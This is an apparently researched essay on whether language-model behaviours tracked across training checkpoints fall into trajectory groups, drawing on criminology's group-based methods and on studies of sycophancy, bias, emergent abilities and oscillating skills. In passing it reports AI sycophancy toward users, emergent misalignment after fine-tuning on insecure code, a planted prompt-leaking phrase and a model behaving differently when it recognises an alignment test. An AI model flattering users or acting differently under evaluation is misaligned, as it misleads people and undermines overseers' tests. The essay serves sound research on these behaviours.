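# Clustering the Trajectories of Emerging Behaviors Across Training Checkpoints

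## Training checkpoints, developing behaviors and trajectory groups

Trajectory-group methods are statistical techniques that use repeated measurements to group cases that change in similar ways over time. Criminologists devised them in the early 1990s to study how offending rises and falls with age, and psychologists soon used them to study childhood aggression. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also change as developers train them. They gain abilities, some abruptly, and develop unintended behaviors, such as telling users what they want to hear. Developers can save copies of a model throughout training, test each copy, and plot a curve for each behavior, much as criminologists plot an offender's convictions by age. It is an open question whether these curves fall into a few groups and whether trajectory-group methods could find them.

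### How developers train a language model

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training starts from random weights. A program feeds in text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes those tokens more probable. Each round of adjustments is called a step.

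The quantity that these steps push down is the loss. For next-token prediction it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token xₜ after the tokens before it. If the right token had a probability of one half, it adds 0.69 to the sum; if it had one in a hundred, it adds 4.6. Low loss means good prediction.

Training goes through several stages, and probably the best public record of them is for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of crawled text, academic papers and similar material. Mid-training follows, on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and in which they deliberately included some instructions and worked reasoning. The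 model then trains on long documents to learn to handle long inputs. The result is a base model, which continues text competently but is not yet an assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference optimization, commonly done with direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to favor the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

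Not all models go through the post-training stages in the same order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages for several open models, and Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, while OLMo 2 does the reverse. One branch of Olmo 3 skips supervised fine-tuning. So "after fine-tuning" can refer to different points in training, depending on the model.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers choose how often to save one. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which continues the training of a small OLMo 2 model, has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, every 500 in DPO and every 200 in reinforcement learning. A lineage is the chain of checkpoints from early pretraining to one released model. A run is one complete training of a model from one random start, and the seed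 is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

Seeds matter because most published curves come from a single run. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often models prefer a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, and compared ten runs of a small model, Pythia 410M, that differed only in seed. The overall curves looked similar. On one of the two benchmarks, the final overall scores spanned 3.94 percentage points, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.44. A single run's curve for a narrow behavior may therefore reflect the seed as much as the behavior.

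### From a behavior to a curve

Loss can be plotted as a curve over training. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on how a model's internal mechanisms form, Kendiukhov (2025) reports evidence that pretraining loss predicts a model's abilities better than its size does. But loss is an average over all text, so a particular behavior can change a lot while the loss barely changes. To follow a behavior's trajectory, meaning its sequence of scores over training, researchers have to give the same test to successive checkpoints and plot the scores against steps or tokens.

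*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracks sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers an opinion but no new evidence, across 741 checkpoints of 30 lineages. Each of the 240 main test items is a short moral story, such as one in which somebody puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict ("wrong" or "acceptable") themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same place. The user then replies with either an opposing opinion or a neutral remark, and the researchers measure the probability that the model's second verdict differs from the first. The score is that probability after the opposing opinion minus that probability after the neutral remark.

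The subtraction makes a large difference. At the end of the first pretraining stage of OLMo-3 7B, the model changed its verdict after the neutral remark 46% of the time. Without the control, this instability would have looked like sycophancy.

### The shapes that researchers want to tell apart

The simplest trajectory is a gradual rise. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) tracks LilMoo, a compact Hindi model, about every ten billion tokens. Its scores on three benchmarks rise steadily with small fluctuations, while its score on another rises early and then levels off. Social bias also rises early and then levels off in the models that Yahia and colleagues tested. In a small OLMo 2 model, bias rises most steeply within the first 7% of pretraining, and later stages change its overall level very little.

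Other behaviors appear suddenly. Kendiukhov describes a 2022 analysis of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues, in which every model with more than one layer abruptly improved at in-context learning, the use of earlier text in the prompt to predict later text, at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Huang and Cai found that OLMo-3 7B's sycophancy score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when mid-training introduced data with instructions.

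In delayed generalization, or grokking, a model first memorizes its training data and only much later starts to handle examples it has not seen. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's accuracy at locating artificial noise in its own internal activity stays near chance for most of pretraining and rises only in the last checkpoints. This is a late onset, but to call it grokking, one would also need to show that the model had memorized its training data long before.

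Some behaviors emerge during training and then disappear as it continues. Kendiukhov's survey lists in-context learning among the strategies that can be transient in this way.

More strangely, a behavior can oscillate between checkpoints. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models arithmetic questions after a few worked examples whose answers ran 1, 2, 3, so a model could either do the sum or continue the count. The accuracy of OLMo3-32B was 81% at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion, while loss and ordinary benchmarks looked stable. The swings also appear in the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, before any written replies are graded, which makes a noisy test a less plausible explanation. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, by contrast, treats erratic scores on four of LilMoo's benchmarks as a reason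 to doubt those benchmarks.

A decline in a behavior after fine-tuning can damage the model or fix a flaw, depending on the behavior. The tendency to abandon a verdict under pressure fell from the OLMo-3 7B base to its conversational version, but rose from the same base to the reasoning version. Both changes were modest, around 0.15 or less on Huang and Cai's score.

Some curves stay near 0% throughout pretraining, as Wen and colleagues found for OLMo3-7B on a letter-counting task with misleading examples. K2-Horizon 3.7B, another open model, was instead already sycophantic at the first checkpoint that Huang and Cai measured, and its sycophancy showed no lasting trend over the 53 checkpoints up to the end of mid-training.

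### Where trajectory groups come from

Criminologists faced a similar problem in reverse, with one very robust curve but no agreement on what produced it. Crime rates climb steeply through adolescence, peak at about age 17 and drop fast in early adulthood. Sampson and Laub (2016) recall in *Turning Points and the Future of Life-Course Criminology* that a 1986 US National Research Council report on criminal careers set off fierce debates. The report's supporters wanted to study separately when people start offending, how often they offend and when they stop, because each might have different causes. Its best-known opponents, Travis Hirschi and Michael Gottfredson, held that the age curve was the same everywhere and that following people for decades would add little. The average curve could not resolve the dispute because very different sets of individual lives can produce the same average.

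The psychologist Terrie Moffitt argued in *Adolescence-Limited and Life-Course-Persistent Antisocial Behavior* (1993) that the curve combines two kinds of offender. A small group behaves antisocially from early childhood onward, and a much larger one does so only as teenagers. In a cohort of 1,037 New Zealand children, 5% of the boys were rated above average for antisocial behavior at every assessment from age 3 to age 15. Between 11 and 15, about a third of the sample joined them in delinquency. At 15 the newcomers matched the first group in the variety and frequency of their offenses and in how often they appeared in juvenile court. Somebody who saw the boys only at that age could have told delinquents from non-delinquents, but not the two kinds of delinquent from each other, because the difference lay in their earlier behavior.

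Moffitt sorted people by rules fixed in advance. In the same year, Nagin and Land (1993) published a model that estimates the groups from the data, in *Age, Criminal Careers, and Population Heterogeneity*. They used conviction records from age 10 to 32 for 403 males, 36% of whom had at least one conviction. Their model treats a person's convictions as random counts around an underlying rate. That rate and how it changes with age can differ between people in ways that no recorded characteristic explains. They found four classes: non-offenders, high-rate chronic offenders, low-rate chronic offenders, and people who offended only in adolescence.

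In *Overview of a Semi-Parametric, Group-Based Approach for Analyzing Trajectories of Development*, Nagin (2002) illustrates the question the method answers with a contrast from the statistician Stephen Raudenbush. Nearly all young children's vocabularies grow, so it makes sense to ask for the average growth curve and how far each child departs from it. But many people are never very depressed, some always are, and others become depressed, so an average "trajectory of depression" describes hardly anyone. For problems like this, Nagin asks how many distinct courses there are, what each looks like and what share of the population follows it.

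Sorting curves into types by eye can be unreliable, as a study of aggression among 1,037 Montreal boys shows. Two psychologists had sorted such boys by hand into five types of fighter. When Nagin and Richard Tremblay fitted a group model to data from the same project, they found four groups: boys with little or no aggression (about 15%), moderate decliners (50%), boys who started high and declined (30%), and boys with chronic aggression (5%). Three of these groups matched types on the psychologists' list. The list's "late-onset" and "variable" fighters matched no group and may have been chance variation. The list also lacked the moderate decliners, the largest group.

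A similar test partly supported Moffitt's theory. Nagin, David Farrington and Moffitt fitted groups to the convictions of 403 London males. They found the predicted adolescent group and a high-rate group, but the high-rate group's offending fell steeply after 18, contrary to the theory. They also found a low-rate chronic group that the theory had not predicted. These results don't prove that people come in types. Nagin and Tremblay (2005), in *Developmental Trajectory Groups*, themselves warn that individuals do not belong to a trajectory group, and developmental scientists still dispute how real the groups are.

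### What the groups would be good for in training

Researchers named the training curves (jump, plateau, oscillation and so on) by looking at plots and describing what they saw. Some of the names may mark real differences in how behaviors develop, some may describe noise, and a common pattern may have no name yet. Do behaviors in training fall into a few kinds of development, and would knowing the kind help anyone predict, monitor or explain them?

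Some evidence suggests that training resembles depression more than vocabulary. Loss falls in every successful run, but sycophancy was present from the first measured checkpoint in K2-Horizon, jumped in mid-training in OLMo-3 7B and stayed low until supervised fine-tuning in Apertus v1 8B. An average of those three curves would not describe any of the models. But the example also complicates a simple version of the idea, because it means that sycophancy has no single kind of trajectory. Each kind would have to be assigned to a behavior in a particular model on particular data.

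A group model describes completed trajectories, but a developer trying to predict a behavior in the middle of a run has only the first part of the curve. Knowing the groups helps if that early part shows which group the trajectory belongs to, or if the behavior follows the same kind of trajectory as in earlier runs. Overall social bias did follow the same kind of trajectory across the ten seeds that Yahia and colleagues compared. The history may also help to explain and repair a behavior after the run is over. Yahia and colleagues conclude from the early plateau in bias that effective debiasing has to happen in pretraining, because post-training comes too late to change much.

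How often a model needs to be tested during training depends on the shape of the behavior's trajectory. Testing every checkpoint for every behavior takes a lot of compute, so researchers already guess at the shape and test fewer checkpoints. Yahia and colleagues had seen that bias appears early, so they tested the first 20 checkpoints and then only one in every 5% of each stage. This is sensible for a behavior that rises early and stays level, but it would be close to useless for one that oscillates. The collapse in OLMo3-32B's arithmetic fits inside a window of 40 billion tokens, in a pretraining run of about 5.5 trillion. A developer who tested every 100 billion tokens, 55 times in all, would have at best a two-in-five chance of testing within that window. Matching the spacing at which Wen and colleagues detected the collapse would take about 275 tests.

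Missing such a swing can lead developers to build on a worse checkpoint. Wen and colleagues gave the same post-training to a checkpoint that did well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of hard science questions and the later one scored 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier one was also much more robust to an attack in which somebody writes the opening words of the model's reply (53% against 21%).

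## Choosing the cases and the measure

Before sorting trajectories into groups, a researcher has to decide what counts as a case, since each case gets its own trajectory. Criminologists rarely had to think about this, because their case was a person and their score was usually a count of convictions. In model training, the case can be a behavior, a test question, a token or a whole run. The choice of score matters just as much, because the same checkpoints can produce a gradual curve under one score and an abrupt one under another.

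### What could count as a case

The obvious choice is to treat each behavior in one run as a case, so that a group is a set of behaviors that developed similarly in that model. This rarely gives more than a few dozen cases, and each score is an average over many test questions.

Using individual questions as cases gives far more curves. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, has 14,042 questions. A group of questions might share a skill that nobody had named, or only a similar level of difficulty. The curves are noisy, though, because marking a question right or wrong gives only ones and zeros. Using single tokens as cases gives millions of curves. A group would then be a set of predictions that become easier at the same time, like the grammatical constructions that *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found by clustering losses.

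A different design fixes the behavior and varies the seed, which is the closest match to studying a cohort of people. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia and looked for the point at which each run could first continue a repeated sequence correctly. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned to do this, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, but at different points in training. They did not cluster the curves, but finding separate groups of runs would mean that one training recipe has several typical outcomes.

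Cases can also be pairs of a behavior and a model, such as sycophancy in OLMo-3 7B and sycophancy in K2-Horizon 3.7B. Each group would then be a course of development shared by various behaviors in various models. Since sycophancy developed so differently in those two models, this design is probably the most informative. It would show whether a behavior tends to stay in the same group from one model to the next, but its statistics are also the most complicated.

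### Why curves from one run are not independent

Trajectory-group methods assume that each case is drawn independently from a population. They calculate the probability of each case's scores under a proposed set of groups, then multiply those probabilities together. The assumption is roughly right for a cohort of boys, because most boys' convictions have little to do with one another, though some boys are brothers or commit crimes together.

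Behaviors in one run share the same weights, data order, and schedule for the size of each weight update, so a problem at one checkpoint can make many curves dip together. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) show how closely curves can be connected in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss, the three models fell on the same curve for each benchmark. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start, while scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

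All 12 curves are approximately functions of one falling number, even though they appear to form two trajectory groups. The four that began rising together are an English exam, a Chinese exam, school mathematics problems and a Chinese translation of the same problems, so they are closer to two cases than to four.

Behaviors can also affect each other directly. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) briefly continued training a partly trained OLMo 2 model, with the answers to one benchmark making up about 1% of the data, and then tested it on all the benchmarks. Training on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no such effects among ten narrower interventions, such as teaching the model about fictional entities or planting a phrase that makes it leak its prompt.

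This could be an easy way to screen cases before clustering, by merging behaviors that strongly affect each other. It would not remove dependence that comes from shared causes. For example, two behaviors that don't influence each other would still both respond if developers changed the size of the adjustments.

Ignoring dependence between curves makes an analysis overconfident. A hundred curves that are variations on three will seem to support a much finer grouping than three curves could. Using runs with different seeds largely avoids this problem, because the runs share a training recipe but not weights. When each case is a pair of a behavior and a model, the analysis has to account for dependence between behaviors in the same model and between models on the same behavior. Models from the same family also often share training data.

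### How scoring can turn gradual progress into a jump

In 2022, a widely cited paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), described tasks that smaller models failed and larger ones could do. A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long, and that the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

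exact-match accuracy ≈ pᴸ,

while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). Take a five-token answer and let p rise evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 0.5. Accuracy goes 3%, 8%, 17%, 33%, 59%. With longer answers the curve stays near zero for longer and then bends more sharply.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by counting the tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, and the jump in performance became a steady slope. They also generated more test questions and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the sums did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scores, exact match and one that gives full credit if the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise.

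They did not rule out real jumps. They compared finished models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. If a researcher clustered exact-match curves, tasks with long answers would tend to land in a "sudden" group and tasks with short answers in a "gradual" one because of how the tests are scored.

Several later studies looked for jumps that still appear with a continuous score. Du and colleagues found that the probability of the right option on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart also turned upward at a loss of about 2.2. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) randomized the last layers of a small Qwen model 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the runs split into two clusters in loss as well as in accuracy.

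In the Pythia runs, Baherwani and colleagues saw the probability of the correct token stay very small and then leap between two neighboring checkpoints. The leap alone isn't decisive, because probability is a curved function of log-probability. A log-probability that climbs evenly through −6, −4, −2 and 0 gives probabilities of about 0.2%, 2%, 14% and 100%. Their second experiment is more convincing. They took 16 attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, and copied their attention patterns from the checkpoint after the leap into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, and a scoring artifact would not explain why a specific internal change has that effect.

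*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. This seems right, and for clustering it means fitting the groups twice, once to accuracy and once to a continuous score, and distrusting any group that appears in only one of the two fits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks, such as varying prompts and separating easy questions from hard ones.

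A continuous score such as the log-probability of the right answer can improve while the model is still no better at choosing that answer. On three multiple-choice tasks, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that larger models gave more probability to right and wrong answers alike, until at some size the two probabilities separated and accuracy rose. The gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers is safer to track.

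### What an average can hide

A benchmark's average score can stay flat while scores on some questions rise and scores on others fall. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the MMLU questions into ten levels of difficulty and scored 56 models that differed in training compute. As compute increased, performance on hard questions got worse and then improved, while performance on easy questions improved, got worse and improved again. The early changes roughly canceled out, so the average stayed flat until both kinds of question were improving, and then it rose sharply.

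One of the hard questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, smaller models gave 29% probability to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but misses the negation can do worse here than one that guesses at random.

Part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They defined difficulty by the smaller models' scores, then plotted the curves of those same models. The weakest models are close to guessing on every question. As models become more confident, their scores will rise on some questions and fall on others, and sorting by average score will put the questions where scores fell in the "hard" group. Anyone who groups questions by their results and then interprets the shapes of the groups' curves runs the same risk.

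Averaging over runs can mislead in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some runs did well and others did badly, with few near the average in between. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped suddenly.

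### Whether models learn skills in the same order

Researchers sometimes reduce each trajectory to its onset, which makes curves from different models easy to compare. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues used onsets to test their implicit curriculum hypothesis that models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations built from them. They wrote 91 small tasks and scored them by exact match. Fifty-three were simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chained simple operations together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

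Two details of the design are inconsistent. The text describes nine models, but the main table adds Pythia 2.8B, making ten. The 45 pairs in the headline result require ten models; nine would give 36, the number in the appendix. The text also gives about 20 checkpoints in the first trillion tokens and a spacing of roughly 20 billion, but 20 checkpoints in a trillion tokens are about 50 billion apart. The Pythia curves cover only 300 billion tokens, so their spacing must be different again. Coarse spacing matters because skills that appear between the same two checkpoints count as tied.

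To compare two models, Liu and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's position in one model's order and its position in the other's. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. With onset defined as 80% accuracy, the correlations ran from .64 to .93 and averaged .81. Copying came early in every model, followed by changes of case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation, with harder and composite tasks mostly at the end.

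The agreement depends heavily on how one defines onset. The threshold for onset can be absolute, meaning the same for every model, or relative, meaning a fraction of each model's best score on a given task. The comparison below uses the nine-model set.

| Definition of onset | Average ρ | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% accuracy | .860 | .597 to .955 |
| 80% accuracy, held for three checkpoints | .790 | .599 to .961 |
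| 50% of the model's best score | .528 | .085 to .866 |
| 80% of the model's best score | .500 | .077 to .773 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds give models credit for poor performance. A model whose best score on a task is 4% passes half of its best at 2%, which hardly counts as having the skill. This objection is fair, but absolute thresholds have their own problem, because the tasks a model never learns all tie for last place. If two models learned the same half of the tasks in unrelated orders and never learned the other half, their rank correlation would still be about .86. If they never learned a quarter of the tasks, it would be about .57. The correlation of .81 therefore reflects agreement on both which tasks are learned and the order in which they are learned. Recalculating it for only the tasks that both models learned would separate the two.

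The evidence on combinations is weaker than the evidence on order. Liu and colleagues report that 54 of 76 composite tasks appeared no earlier than their components. Another 19 appeared before one component (weak inversions) and three appeared before both (strong inversions). They built only 38 composite tasks and do not explain the figure of 76. All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter. The stand-alone test of that skill uses whole phrases and the composite versions use single words, so the stand-alone test may simply be harder.

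Exact-match scoring also favors the expected order, because a composite answer is right only if every step is right. If a model is 90% accurate on one step and 85% on another, and the errors are independent, it gets about 77% on the combination. Both components then pass the 80% threshold before the composite does, even if combining them takes no extra skill.

The researchers also predicted whole trajectories. For each task, they computed a "function vector" by averaging the model's internal activity over the prompts it answered correctly. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar trajectories. For each of 26 composite tasks, they hid the trajectory and estimated it from those of the other tasks in the same model, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. The squared correlation between predicted and actual trajectories averaged .68 to .84, depending on the model, and the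 typical error was 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. When they predicted from the simple tasks alone, the error grew by 13.5 points on average.

These are good results, although squared correlation is a lenient measure. Any two rising curves correlate to some extent, and a prediction at half the right height can still get a perfect score. The method also needs correct answers to compute a task's vector, so although it can estimate a curve that nobody measured, it can't predict a skill that the model does not yet have.

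None of this shows that trajectories come in groups. To show that, we would need to find trajectories gathered around a few shapes or times, with little in between. A shared learning order can exist without groups. If every task followed the same S-shaped curve, shifted later for harder tasks, and difficulty were spread evenly across tasks, every model would learn the tasks in the same order, with a rank correlation of 1, but there would be no groups. Groups can also exist without a shared order. This would happen if some skills always arrived suddenly and others always gradually, but the two kinds were interleaved differently in each model.

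### When the same test measures different things

A trajectory compares scores from different ages, so the test has to measure the same thing at every age. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, uses a definition from 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ).

Here X is the score, ξ is the true level of whatever the test should measure, g is the test-taker's group, and F is the distribution of scores. Test-takers with the same true level should have the same distribution of scores whatever their group. For a trajectory, g is the age or the checkpoint. A count of how often a child hits others fails this condition if aggressive teenagers mostly use threats, because the count would fall with age even if aggression stayed the same. A single question can also fail it. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment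 of Measurement Invariance* (2024) gives the example of a question whose difficulty varies with age.

The equivalent problem in training is that an early checkpoint may have an ability but fail the test because it can't follow the answer format. Developmental psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Infants, for example, look toward a named object well before they can say its name. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B. They gave the model passages with the last word missing and measured the probability it gave the right word. This score rose quickly and leveled off. When they put the same passages inside a prompt that asked which word was most likely to come next, the score kept climbing through training. The model could already predict the word but was still learning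 to handle the question. On puzzles with digits, it likewise improved sooner at choosing between answers than at writing them.

Scores below chance are a useful warning sign. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their 80 copies of Qwen, one of the two clusters scored close to 0% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so those runs were not producing valid answers. The two clusters are real, but they mainly separate runs that learned the answer format from runs that didn't.

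A format problem can also look like a decline. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a checkpoint from continued pretraining that often gave the right short answer but then kept writing as though starting a new web page. The training setup had left out the signal that teaches a model to stop at the end of a document. The strict grading program marked these answers wrong, so a researcher who clustered the scores could have put the tested abilities in a declining group while the model still had them.

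The simplest remedy is to use the least demanding test that works for the whole lineage, such as comparing the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, and to plot the share of validly formatted answers separately. If accuracy and valid formatting jump together while the probability comparison rises steadily, the jump comes from formatting. Huang and Cai's neutral remark serves a similar purpose for sycophancy.

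Psychology's formal tests of invariance are harder to apply here because they usually compare test-takers of equal ability from different groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which compares versions of a benchmark in several languages, points out that equal ability is hard to define when the language changes how well models perform. Checkpoints pose the same problem, because training improves both the ability being tested and the handling of the test's format. Post-training can add another source of change, since a model that recognizes an alignment test may behave differently in it than elsewhere.

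## What checkpoint data are needed

A trajectory shows a model only at the points in training when somebody saved it, however good the score. To group trajectories, a researcher needs checkpoints that are close enough together, from enough runs, and on both sides of every change of training stage. The tests need enough prompts and some repetition. It also helps greatly if the developers kept the order of the training data and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that decides how far to move each weight. No public release offers all of this.

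### Abrupt reversals in pretraining

The best evidence on spacing is the collapse in OLMo3-32B's arithmetic between 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens, from 81% to 0% and back. Wen and colleagues first reported it in a blog post in May 2026. They tested the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and two sizes of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models. The swings can't be due to a planned change of data, because they used only checkpoints from general pretraining, where the text comes in random order from one mixture. Undertraining can't be the cause either, since these models were trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as is efficient for their size under a standard rule.

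Each of their six main tests sets a tempting shortcut against the right answer:

- The examples in the prompt carry flipped labels, such as "negative" for a glowing movie review, and the model has to follow the examples instead of its habits.
- The examples all happen to have the same answer, and the test question has a different one.
- The answers to the examples run in sequence, as in the arithmetic test.
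- The examples are obvious truths and falsehoods, and the test claims are surprising ones, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.
- A puzzle has an intuitive wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10.
- The prompt gives 90 or more unremarkable facts about an unnamed historical figure, and the model has to work out who it is and answer further questions about that person.

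Scores fluctuated on all six tests. In the last test, with Hitler as the figure, OLMo3-32B gave the right name about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onward, but its accuracy on the further questions varied between 20% and 95% at neighboring checkpoints. The smaller OLMo3-7B more often kept using the shortcut. The researchers also fine-tuned successive checkpoints on insecure computer code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The same fine-tuning made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer.

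Wen and colleagues ran the arithmetic test, which has 494 questions, with four random draws of the 32 worked examples. At 81% accuracy, 494 questions give a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so chance variation in the questions can't produce a fall to zero. A damaged checkpoint file is also unlikely, because scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. The choice of metric can't explain the swings either, because they also appear in the answer probabilities.

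A harder objection is that a checkpoint may score badly because of when it was saved, since the optimizer can make weights oscillate even as the model improves overall. If so, one more training step should change the scores. The researchers loaded the optimizer's saved state, took one step on random pretraining documents, and saw almost no change, even with very large updates. This rules out oscillation from one step to the next, but not a slower oscillation over the 20 billion tokens between checkpoints.

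Averaging the weights of several checkpoints often smooths out jitter. Averaging five consecutive checkpoints of OLMo3-32B reduced the swings on the sequence tests but did not eliminate them, so researchers can't count on averaging to turn an unstable lineage into a smooth one.

Wen and colleagues suspect that general solutions and shortcuts compete for limited capacity in the network, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which prevails. In one small experiment, they continued training an OLMo3-32B checkpoint on text that seemed, from the original run, to favor either the shortcut or real arithmetic. Each selection kept the model on the corresponding behavior, while random text left it switching between the two. This is suggestive, but it is a single test on one model. There is also only one run of OLMo3-32B, so nobody knows whether a second would collapse at the same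 point, or at all.

Different tests collapse at different times, which is the most awkward result for clustering. On the flipped-label tests, results on two collections of movie reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and the correlation between sentiment and topic datasets was below 0.1. Results on paraphrases of the same dataset did move together, and correlations were higher in the larger models. So there is usually no generally bad checkpoint that one could find with a single test and discard. An average over several tests can also hide a collapse in one of them.

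### Spacing

If a behavior changes for w tokens and then changes back, a researcher who tests every s tokens has a w/s chance of testing during that episode, provided s is larger than w. The arithmetic collapse lasted less than 40 billion tokens, so tests every 50 billion tokens would have at least a one in five chance of missing it. If it lasted 20 billion tokens, the chance of missing it would be three in five. For example, tests at 2.16 and 2.21 trillion tokens would fall on either side of the failing checkpoint, and the curve might look flat.

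Even with checkpoints every 20 billion tokens, only one falls within the collapse, so we can't tell whether the model failed within a few hundred steps or got worse over most of the interval. A jump between two neighboring checkpoints could likewise be sudden or gradual, and we know only that it began somewhere in that interval. Distinguishing a steep slope from a sudden jump requires several checkpoints during the change.

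The checkpoints need not be evenly spaced. Models change fastest at the start of training. The Pythia models have checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how the last layer of a model develops, used 32 Pythia checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000.

Doubling the gap between checkpoints throughout a long run leaves the later part almost unobserved. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) samples Olmo 3 mostly this way and has no checkpoint between steps 512,000 and 1,024,000, a gap that covers more than a third of pretraining. This is reasonable for studying how a model first picks up grammar, but it would be no use for finding reversals like those of OLMo3-32B, which happened after trillions of tokens. A better plan is to start with doubling gaps and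 then switch to a fixed spacing. Adding ever more checkpoints takes more compute and can also lead a group model to report more spurious groups.

### Number of runs

With a single run, a researcher can't tell whether its trajectory is typical. The best public data on this come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine training runs for each of the five smallest Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten per size. Most runs of the same size developed alike, but two of the ten at 410 million parameters had spikes in their loss and sudden drops in accuracy.

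If a fraction q of all runs follows some course, the chance that n runs include at least one example is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If one run in ten follows a trajectory, a set of ten runs will miss it 35% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Ten seeds can therefore show the common trajectories and give a rough idea of how much the onset of a skill varies by chance, but they provide little information about rare trajectories. In Pythia, average accuracy improves on much the same schedule in most runs, but Baherwani and colleagues found that the onset of one narrow skill, continuing a repeated sequence, differed from run to run.

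Runs with similar averages can still differ on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of different runs using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If the cases are test questions, a group of questions from one run may therefore not stay together in another.

The new runs differ in both their initial weights and their data, so they can't show which of the two caused a difference. Separating the two effects would require changing the initial weights while holding the data order fixed, and then doing the reverse.

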